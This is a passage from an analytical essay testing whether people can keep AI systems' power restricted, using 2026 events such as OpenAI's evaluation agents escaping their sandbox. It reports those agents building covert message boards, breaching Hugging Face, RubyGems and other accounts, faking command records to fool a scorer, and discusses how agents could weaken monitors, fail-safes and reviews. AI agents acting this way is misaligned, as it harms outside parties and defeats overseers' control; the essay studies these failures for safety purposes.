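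There are bottlenecks within research too. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did four fifths of research work ten times as fast and the rest didn't change, research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share infinitely fast, research would go only five times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has become one such limit, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. Computing power for experiments may be another limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, describes this as one of the strongest objections to runaway progress from software alone, but ultimately not a convincing one.

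The reply covers bottlenecks to both building and deploying AI, and the evidence from 2026 bears mostly on building. The joint statement predicted that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would accelerate progress, "but not dramatically so". Cotra describes Anthropic's safety policy as treating a doubling of the pace due to AI as dramatic acceleration. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts only moderately against the reply, because bottlenecks can appear later and METR's estimates are so uncertain.

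The evidence has almost no bearing on deployment. METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and it considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. A model could improve twice as fast on such tasks without being any closer to running a hospital ward. METR's findings therefore concern the speed of research and largely do not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for most of the economy.

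AI research may be an exception. An agent learning to drive or practice medicine has to wait for traffic or patients, but one learning to do AI research already works where its skill will be used. Its experiments return results within hours, and its failures mostly waste computing time. The outside world therefore limits this skill less than almost any other. Skill at research and programming could also help a system a good deal in escaping its developer's control, which would not require understanding Alzheimer's disease. The bottleneck reply is therefore a better defense of the forecast of slow economic change than of the case for control inside a developer.

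The same footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Anthropic says it has not been achieved, and METR's findings on autonomous contributions are consistent with this. But if full automation of AI research would be strong evidence against their view, partial automation that has already sped up progress should count as weaker evidence against it.

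Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, changed their forecasts much further. In even the most aggressive of their earlier models, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 was below 4%. They now expect that some time in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

### Rapid gains in secret

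In the eleventh point of their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. They want companies to quickly share information about capability trends, control techniques and safety incidents with the public.

Anthropic's record in 2026 meets this standard only in part. It gave METR access, and METR published its main conclusions a week after the work ended. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might have disagreed about it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing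 power between capability and safety work before METR had reached any conclusion. In September, Anthropic had proposed that developers measure three things, one of which was how they allocate computing power.

An earlier case shows how much can depend on wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. A private version gave a central estimate of just under twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

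Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't test Narayanan and Kapoor's reply against the best available evidence. The details they would need might also show a competitor which obstacles to remove.

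## The containment failures of 2026: was the power granted or taken?

When an AI system has code access, credentials or research authority inside its developer, it is usually because somebody there wanted work done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet, into another company's servers and eventually into OpenAI's research cluster. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted them to have any of this access. If the agents took that power, there is reason to doubt the third step of the reconstructed argument, that a system's power comes from people's decisions about its access, autonomy and resources.

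Two first-hand accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and published a longer technical report alongside it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their text. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it misled them.

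### From installing packages to Hugging Face's servers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no approved way of contacting each other. They could install software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that keep its public models from doing so.

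Some of the tasks probably can't be done. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

The discussions began in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May some agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator rights over it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic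 brought Artifactory down. OpenAI's security team closed the route to administrator rights and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the notes. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had built a new message board through what Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) calls "a completely different mechanism".

About 1,200 agents used the new board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the public internet. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access in several clusters. By OpenAI's count in the technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging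 Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. So they mostly looked for information about the scorer, not for answers, and some hoped to find that information at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the evaluation never made that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and received full marks.

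The attack affected others besides Hugging Face. The agents took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up, and used it as a base for the attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that they also compromised four accounts on four other services. Two of the accounts gave only read access. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

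The way the attack ended is a little alarming. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but doesn't know which or why. Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to stop the evaluation. The staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

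### Which of the power was granted

For an agent with code access, power counted as granted if the agent reached it by permitted paths, and as acquired if it got there through a flaw or a leaked credential. By this distinction, the events of May to July involved both kinds of power.

| What the agents obtained | What it depended on | Granted or acquired |
|---|---|---|
| The message board in May | Credentials OpenAI had issued for installing packages | Granted |
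| Internet access in May | A flaw in Artifactory | Acquired |
| The message board in July | The minimal permissions needed to install packages | Granted |
| Internet access in July | Another flaw in Artifactory, unknown until then | Acquired |
| The Modal customer's sandbox | An entry point left open to the whole internet | Disputable |
| Hugging Face accounts | Credentials exposed on the internet | Acquired |
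| Hugging Face servers | Those credentials and previously unknown flaws | Acquired |
| OpenAI's research cluster | Flaws in Artifactory and in the operating system | Acquired |

The agents in May built the message board with access they already had. OpenAI calls the board unauthorised, which is accurate in the sense that nobody wanted it. Artifactory let anyone with the shared credential write files, and the agents could leave messages in those files. The Tymshare compiler was in much the same position, since it had permission to write where the billing records were kept. As METR understands it, Artifactory was never designed to keep its users' activity separate, so the access list did not show that an agent with permission to install a package could also communicate with a thousand other agents.

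The board then did much to make the rest possible. METR describes milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar skill probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments ran a high risk of ending the run of the agent that tried them, so only a group could benefit from the result. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early so that the others might learn about the scorer. Here a power that agents had been granted, without anyone foreseeing it, helped them acquire others that nobody would have granted. Bales expects roughly this sequence from power-seeking systems.

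The Modal sandbox is harder to classify as a case of power granted or taken. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a customer had left an entry point exposed that let anyone on the internet run code inside its sandboxes, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. So a person did make the access possible, but that person had no connection with OpenAI's evaluation and had presumably never heard of the agents. If leaving an entry point exposed counts as a person's decision about a system's access, the third step of the argument comes closer to being true, but the fourth becomes hopeless, because keeping the agents' access restricted would then require every stranger on the internet to be careful.

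Some power also passed from agent to agent, through decisions that no person made. The agent that found the 14 credentials posted them to the board for the others. Another paused after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Then a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

The third step is false as stated, because the agents had power over Hugging Face's servers that no person had decided to give them. A defender could correctly point out that OpenAI decided to connect the sandboxes to Artifactory, and that an agent in a sandbox with no connections would have got nowhere. But few people would say that a householder who has a door has given a burglar the silver. A more modest version seems defensible: people's decisions settle where a system starts, and how far it gets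 from there depends on its skill, its persistence and the flaws in its surroundings.

This classification doesn't depend on whether the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, since a program could acquire access by accident. But many did recognise it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued after observing that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

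The record also offers some evidence about why a system would acquire power. METR had its AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on what would help their own task and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the gathering of resources that people who hold the superintelligence view have long predicted. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and the agents' goal was to pass a test, so the counts are tentative. Still, the behaviour was much closer to that prediction than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of a robot sent to buy paperclips would have suggested.

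### Other escapes, and one that testers asked for

The Hugging Face case is the best documented of several. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents under evaluation that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and others that attacked a software repository, trying to upload malicious software. Reuters reported the second case on 11 September, identifying the repository as RubyGems and saying the attack came before the one on Hugging Face. Permission to take a hacking test would not cover uploading malicious software to RubyGems, which distributes packages for the programming language Ruby. An agent that could publish there might affect the machines of people who had never dealt with OpenAI.

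The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. METR cites it as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This makes it less likely that the boards were a quirk of one OpenAI training run, but it doesn't show that the other agents would have gone on to attack anyone.

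Anthropic's sandbox test of Claude Mythos Preview is a different sort of case because the testers told the model to try to escape. The test can provide evidence about the model's skill at escaping and whether a sandbox will hold against a capable model, but it can't show whether the model would have tried to get out if nobody had asked.

### Careless locks or a misaligned burglar

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the computer security and AI safety communities as drawing nearly opposite lessons from these events. Security practitioners largely blame companies that skipped basic precautions, and don't think the agents reached a new milestone in hacking. Much of the technology industry outside AI agrees and speaks of ineptitude and negligence. The AI safety community largely sees a crisis of alignment, which it expects to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. One of the three outside investigators,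 writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

Much in OpenAI's own account supports the security reading. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the board meant. Many workloads shared a single Artifactory credential. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

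But negligence doesn't explain everything. Several of the flaws were unknown even to the company that makes Artifactory, and OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox. The events of early July are even harder to explain by negligence alone. OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in, blocked the route the agents had used, took the shared credential away from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. These steps reduced the power that the agents had been granted, but they were back on the internet by 8 July.

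A security engineer would answer that OpenAI had fixed the wrong thing. It treated the problem as stolen administrator rights and left in place a shared service through which agents could find each other. The criticism is fair, but it also implies that choosing the right fix required somebody to foresee what agents would do with folder names.

Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the two camps. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that the incidents are "primarily a security story". They agree with the safety community that technical and policy measures are urgent. But they reject the assumption that an agent escaping its controls is a catastrophe in itself, and would rather ask what harm the agent could do. They consider hacking the most urgent danger at present because its unusual properties let agents carry it out autonomously,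 and they want separate defences against other specific dangers, such as biological weapons. They also now find it plausible that better agents will shift the balance in computer security towards attackers.

This is a change of emphasis from 2025. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divided AI's risks into accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. They foresaw an agent that escapes and classed it as a misalignment risk. It can also be a security problem, since better security could stop an agent from escaping whatever its reasons for trying. But a company only learns that its sandbox has a hole when something inside tries to leave. An account of the incidents that omits why the agents tried is therefore missing half the cause, the half that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized in 2025 when they classed escape as misalignment.

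They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour of "rogue" agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small. On this account, society gets its warnings early, before agents do serious harm. OpenAI did lock away the model mainly responsible, much as the owners in the paperclip story shut down the robot that steals.

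The evidence for this is good, but the warning came early partly because the agents wanted to fool a grading program and took little interest in fooling the staff. METR found that they only very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. They put great effort into deceiving the automatic scorer, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, they had faked the record of at least one command. Every fake that METR found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to square with METR's finding unless OpenAI means changes to the record after the fact. Even with agents like these, the public first heard of the break-in from its victim. Narayanan and Kapoor want control that works whatever a system's aims are, so it would be a mistake for them to rely much on agents continuing to make little effort to hide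 from people.

### Would a weaker model have done the same?

The dispute over whether people granted the system too much power or its capability did the damage can go on indefinitely, because both sides may be right. If the break-in needed both a lax sandbox and a strong model, then a strict sandbox would have prevented it, as the security practitioners say, and so would a weak model, as their opponents say. In that case, neither factor alone was responsible.

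A narrower question, and one more likely to have an answer, is whether a weaker model with the same access would have done the same. If it would, the access explains the outcome, and the agents' power was effectively granted. If it would not, capability turned a small grant into a large power, and a company that keeps its access rules fixed while its models improve will see more unexpected outcomes.

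Some of the steps probably required little skill, and they look like the results of lax configuration, some of it by people outside OpenAI. Agents partway through their training left a note in a shared folder in May. The Modal customer's sandbox was open to anyone who found it. The Hugging Face credentials were on the public internet, where a patient amateur could have found them.

For other steps, the agents had to discover and combine flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. They did this to get from a package store to the internet in July, and from a few user accounts to Hugging Face's production servers. A much weaker model would very likely have got no further than the package store or the user accounts. An agent in training had already tried to use Artifactory to get onto the internet on 8 May and failed; others succeeded less than three weeks later, partly with information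 from the message board.

The incident nearly provides a direct comparison of two models. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The Sol agents did noticeably less. One checked that exposed credentials worked and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another reproduced a known attack and ran code on one of the company's machines, but the system blocked its attempts to see more of the cluster. Others copied small amounts of private data. The internal model's agents developed the main line of attack and carried it through several clusters.

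OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so Sol is a poor stand-in for a weak model. Sol's 5% share of the agents in the attack also doesn't show how likely a Sol agent was to join, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it ran. METR's data allow a rough estimate. OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts because the agents had dealt with the message board, and 122 of them, about 10%, came from Sol. If Sol supplied a tenth of the agents on the board and a twentieth of those in the attack, a Sol agent on the board was about half as likely to join as one running the internal model. This estimate uses rounded figures and can't separate ability from inclination.

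The model's inclinations seriously complicate the answer. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also trained the model during the weeks when the unintended message board and internet access existed, and some of the cheating in that period earned rewards, which made more cheating likely. A model equally good at hacking but trained differently might have concluded that its task was impossible and stopped.

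A passing remark by METR suggests that the July evaluation included several models besides these two, and hardly any other agents appear in the attack. If those models were weaker and had the same access, this would be the closest thing in the record to the test and would support the view that capability mattered a great deal. But neither METR nor OpenAI identifies the models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

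Two other comparisons hold access roughly constant and vary something else. In one, OpenAI varied how much reasoning its agents could spend on a task, and found that agents with more were more likely to take part in the message board. The same model with the same permissions therefore obtained more power when it could think for longer. Some of that effect may come from time alone, since an agent that runs for days has more chances to find a board and more time to conclude that its task is hopeless.

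The other comparison comes from an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's public products use, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold, though the model's underlying skill had not changed. So a large part of what happened in July depended on what the agents were disposed to attempt, which neither "they granted too much" nor "the model was too capable" explains. This is the best evidence in the case for the safety community's interest in alignment. It also shows that fairly ordinary measures can help a lot, so Kapoor and Narayanan could equally claim it for their side. But even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attempts when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once.

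A last difficulty with the test is that models don't act alone. The Sol agent that ran code on Hugging Face's machine used a method that another agent had worked out, and a second one read private data with a credential it had found on the message board. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. A weaker model that could never have discovered a method itself may still be able to follow another agent's notes. Power that one system acquires can therefore become available to later systems without any person granting it, even if they lack the skill that was first needed to acquire it.

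OpenAI could run the experiment properly. It has older models, knows exactly what access the July agents had, and kept a copy of the message board. It would need an imitation of Hugging Face and two rounds. The older models would start with an empty board in the first round and be able to read what the July agents wrote in the second.

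## Whether the limits on an internal system are outside its control

The last step of the reconstructed argument is that people can keep an AI system's access restricted while its capability grows. The main reason Narayanan and Kapoor give in their guide is that many limits on a system's power "are (and should be) external" to it. For example, a hospital's rules about who may prescribe drugs don't loosen when a model gets better at diagnosis.

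The argument requires limits that the system cannot change or bypass. Being separate from the model is not enough, since that is true of nearly every limit inside a developer, including a settings file that the model is free to edit. OpenAI's package store was separate from the agents it was supposed to keep off the internet in 2026, and they got through it twice. More skilled models can change or bypass more limits, so a limit that holds this year may not hold for next year's model.

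### Who builds and runs each limit

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls that come mostly from older kinds of engineering, such as fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. These methods have a good record with machines that don't write software, such as nuclear reactors, which have no part in maintaining their own shutdown systems. A coding agent, however, might well maintain the program that is meant to halt it.

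| Limit | Who would usually build and run it inside a developer | How an agent could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Evaluation staff, sometimes with outside assessors | By writing the test code, or behaving differently when it recognises a test |
| Monitoring | Safety and security staff, with AI models reading most of the records | By writing the monitor's code, or hiding what the monitor looks for |
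| Fail-safes and circuit breakers | Infrastructure engineers | By changing the threshold, or the program that checks it |
| Least privilege | Security staff, though any engineer can lend a credential | By editing the access rules, or asking for more access |
| Reversible actions | Engineers who keep backups and histories | By altering the backups, or doing harm that no backup can undo |

Most of the people listed in the table work for the same company and use the agent for their own work. A security engineer who has forty access rules to update may give the file to the agent for the same reason the others use it.

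### When the agent writes the safeguard

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and another copy of Claude checks proposed changes. A company's agents will probably write much of its safety software as well, unless the company deliberately keeps them away from it.

A safeguard that an agent wrote can still restrict the agent if someone independent checks the code and the agent can't change it afterwards. The company can fairly easily prevent the agent from changing the code by requiring a named employee to approve any change to its repository. The independent check is harder, because reviewers already have far more code to read than they used to and increasingly rely on AI to read it.

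Of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor list, the best one here is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They note that people already use it on AI-generated code. A small, well-understood program can check every step of the proof, so the safeguard would hold even if an untrusted agent wrote both the safeguard and the proof.

The weak point of a proof is its specification, because somebody has to decide what to prove. Engineers trying to prove that OpenAI's package store kept its sandboxes off the internet might have found the flaws that let the agents out. But they would not have discovered that agents could leave each other notes in the store, because nobody had thought to forbid it.

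Using a second AI as the reviewer is cheaper but gives less assurance, because a copy of the model that wrote the code may have the same blind spots. A simpler model probably shares fewer of them, but it can also analyze less of the code.

### Limits in hardware, budgets, law and outside parties

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) draws on work by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum that divides control into engineering, socio-technical and governance layers. This division is useful here because a system that can rewrite programs may be unable to change a contract or a law.

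Hardware is the most obvious limit outside an internal system's control. Programming skill can't send data through an unplugged cable or add a chip to a cluster. But an agent that rewrites the training code to run twice as fast gets twice as much work from the same chips. Improving a system's technical design can therefore loosen an external limit but can't remove it. Some limits that sound like hardware are mostly software. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a separate computer, and the boundary of a company's network depends largely on software settings.

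An agent can't raise its own budget, at least if the finance department controls the account. But people raise it when the agent does good work, as the growing AI bills of OpenAI's researchers suggest. A spending cap will therefore probably rise with capability, whereas the argument depends on access staying restricted.

Laws apply to the company rather than the agent, which no fine will deter, so they limit an agent only if they change what the company does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, describes processes for assessing and reducing the gravest risks. These apply to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. The AI Futures Project doubts that the law would stay outside the control of a company with superintelligence. It thinks the company could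 use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That is speculative, but companies already lobby without superintelligence, sometimes successfully.

In the Hugging Face case, the clearest external limit came from Hugging Face's own staff, who locked the remaining agents out of servers that OpenAI didn't run. Outsiders can also inspect a developer's safeguards, and in 2026 outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November OpenAI announced a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A better test of the assessors' independence would be whether they could stay after a disagreement or stop a job themselves.

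The limits furthest from an agent's reach tend to be the slowest. A legislature needs months or years to act and an assessor needs weeks, while an agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. A developer therefore can't replace its software limits with external ones, but it can use external ones to check whether the software limits work and to hold someone accountable when they don't.

### What the company does after a catch

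Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful changes to its developer's code, and review catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. That sounds like excellent review. The chance that at least one change gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%.

Now suppose the reviewer is no better, but the company ends all of the agent's access the first time the reviewer catches a harmful change. The agent can succeed only if the reviewer misses its first attempt, so its chance of success falls to 1%. If the company instead ends access at the *k*th catch, the chance that a harmful change gets through first is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 3% for the third catch and 10% for the tenth.

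A quick response can make up for mediocre review. If the reviewer catches only nine changes in ten but the first catch ends all access, the chance that at least one change gets through is 10%, compared with 63% for the much better reviewer whose catches have no consequences.

False alarms give companies an understandable reason not to work this way. Suppose an agent also makes 1,000 harmless changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them. A strict rule would shut the agent down ten times a day. Staff would soon start looking into each alarm, finding an ordinary bug, and letting the agent carry on. A harmful change can look a lot like an ordinary bug, so the company would gradually move back towards the 63% case without deciding to.

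Closing one session is also not enough to end "all access". If the company stops one copy of the model and starts another with the same permissions, the new copy gets its own first attempt. In July, OpenAI caught its agents with administrator rights over the package store, closed the route they had used and resumed the evaluations, which left the agents with most of their opportunities.

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. If all 100 changes are of one kind, and the reviewer either recognises that kind or doesn't, there is a 1% chance that all 100 get through, and otherwise none do. If the agent learns from each rejection what the reviewer looks for, the chance that at least one gets through is higher than 63%. Ending the agent's access at the first catch helps with both problems because it leaves the agent little chance to learn, but it doesn't help if the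 reviewer can't see the harm at all.

### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

In the calculation, access ends immediately. In practice, somebody has to notice a problem, decide what to do and have a way to do it. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safeguards in some detail.

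OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A sandbox restricts what each model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and another boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this defensive use of AI, though it works only if the models report every hole they find.

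The company can also stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on a researcher remembering to put an off switch in a particular program. This almost exactly matches Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a fail-safe, and it is about as external to the model as a software control can be. However, it can't recall a message the model has already sent.

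The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, and the decision may take much longer. On 20 September an agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent kept running for hours. OpenAI had already announced a tighter rule, under which it would halt any flagged process unless staff could confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Either the rule didn't yet cover this job or it failed the first time it was needed. OpenAI's newer measures automatically stop a research job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so stopping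 the job in that case no longer depends on human deliberation, the slowest part of the response.

At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work. The review tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. OpenAI monitors all use, and employees who code with the model must normally use a tool that sends risky-looking actions back to them. But at this stage the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment.

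The last step of the argument holds up better during research than after employees start using a model. During research, OpenAI tightened access as its models became more capable, much as Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. When employees start using a model, access widens sharply, and safety depends partly on the model's alignment, which their argument was meant not to rely on. OpenAI considers alignment insufficient as the only protection during research. If the source code that internal models can access includes the code for the monitors or for Control Room, those limits may also be within the models' reach. Keeping the models out of those few repositories would barely affect most engineers' work.

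The people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough mostly work for OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company regards a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation, as a goal.

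### Market forces and work that no customer sees

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that market forces would do most to keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their best example is self-driving cars, where the companies with poor safety records fell behind. The public could see those cars crash, but hardly anyone outside an AI company sees the mistakes made by a coding agent the company uses internally.

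This may not matter for ordinary errors. If a developer's own agent deletes a month of training data, the developer bears the loss, so it probably has a stronger incentive to prevent that kind of error than a vendor selling the agent to customers.

The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on others, or when the agent's work looks good. An agent that finishes every task on time while quietly collecting credentials will probably look reliable to its manager. Narayanan and Kapoor write that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once raced to the bottom on safety because the harm fell on others, and because customers and workers found safety hard to judge. They also argue that market discipline works better in transport than in social media because people can quickly trace a crash to a product. After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI took days to connect it with its own agents,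 so internal AI seems closer to social media in this respect.

Control also costs money that a rival might save. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* contrasts OpenAI's decision to slow down and pay for monitoring with Anthropic's argument days earlier, based on a 186-page risk report, that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards, but the contrast shows that competition doesn't push every company towards the same precautions at the same time. OpenAI's spending is some evidence for the market-forces claim, since bad publicity presumably encouraged it, but that publicity came only after the agents had broken into another company.

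OpenAI doesn't seem to think the market is enough either. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to adopt interventions that "shift incentives" and to require developers to secure the systems they control. However, a company that has already paid for precautions has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them too.

Kapoor and Narayanan now rely less on the market and more on legal liability, investment in control methods and tools, and changes to how AI companies are run. In their September 2026 essay, they write that standards for how these companies govern themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up.

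Liability works well in a case like Hugging Face's, where a victim can sue. It does much less about an agent that steers the next model's training badly, because people harmed outside the company may not find out for a long time. The governance standards matter more than lawsuits for that kind of risk.

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) suggests what such standards could require. It argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to refuse. To prevent this, it proposes that a named person be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out, that a supervisor have the authority to stop the work, and that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check one. The July break-ins don't fit this account very well, since the agents took much of their access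 rather than being given it. But those two times would be a good test of whether access can stay restricted, because they would show when a company was building models faster than it could check them.

### Alexander's objection that control is not enough

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject the claim that control can make AI safe without alignment, because they expect recursive self-improvement to produce models capable enough to make every "well it can't possibly do this" calculation moot.

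The objection is especially strong against limits inside a developer. Each of those limits depends on a judgement about what the system can't do, such as find a certain flaw or get past a certain reviewer, and the company can test these judgements only on models it already has. If the next model is much better, many of these judgements could be wrong at once. Several layers of defence would then give less protection than you would expect from their separate failure rates. The company might also have little time to notice because, as Alexander and his colleagues point out, AI companies face little regulation and quickly put their newest models to work.

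Narayanan and Kapoor partly reply to this in their original essay. They think a "galaxy brain" in a box is the wrong picture because people will have AI to help them, so overseers will improve along with the systems they oversee. Defenders can also examine a model's internals.

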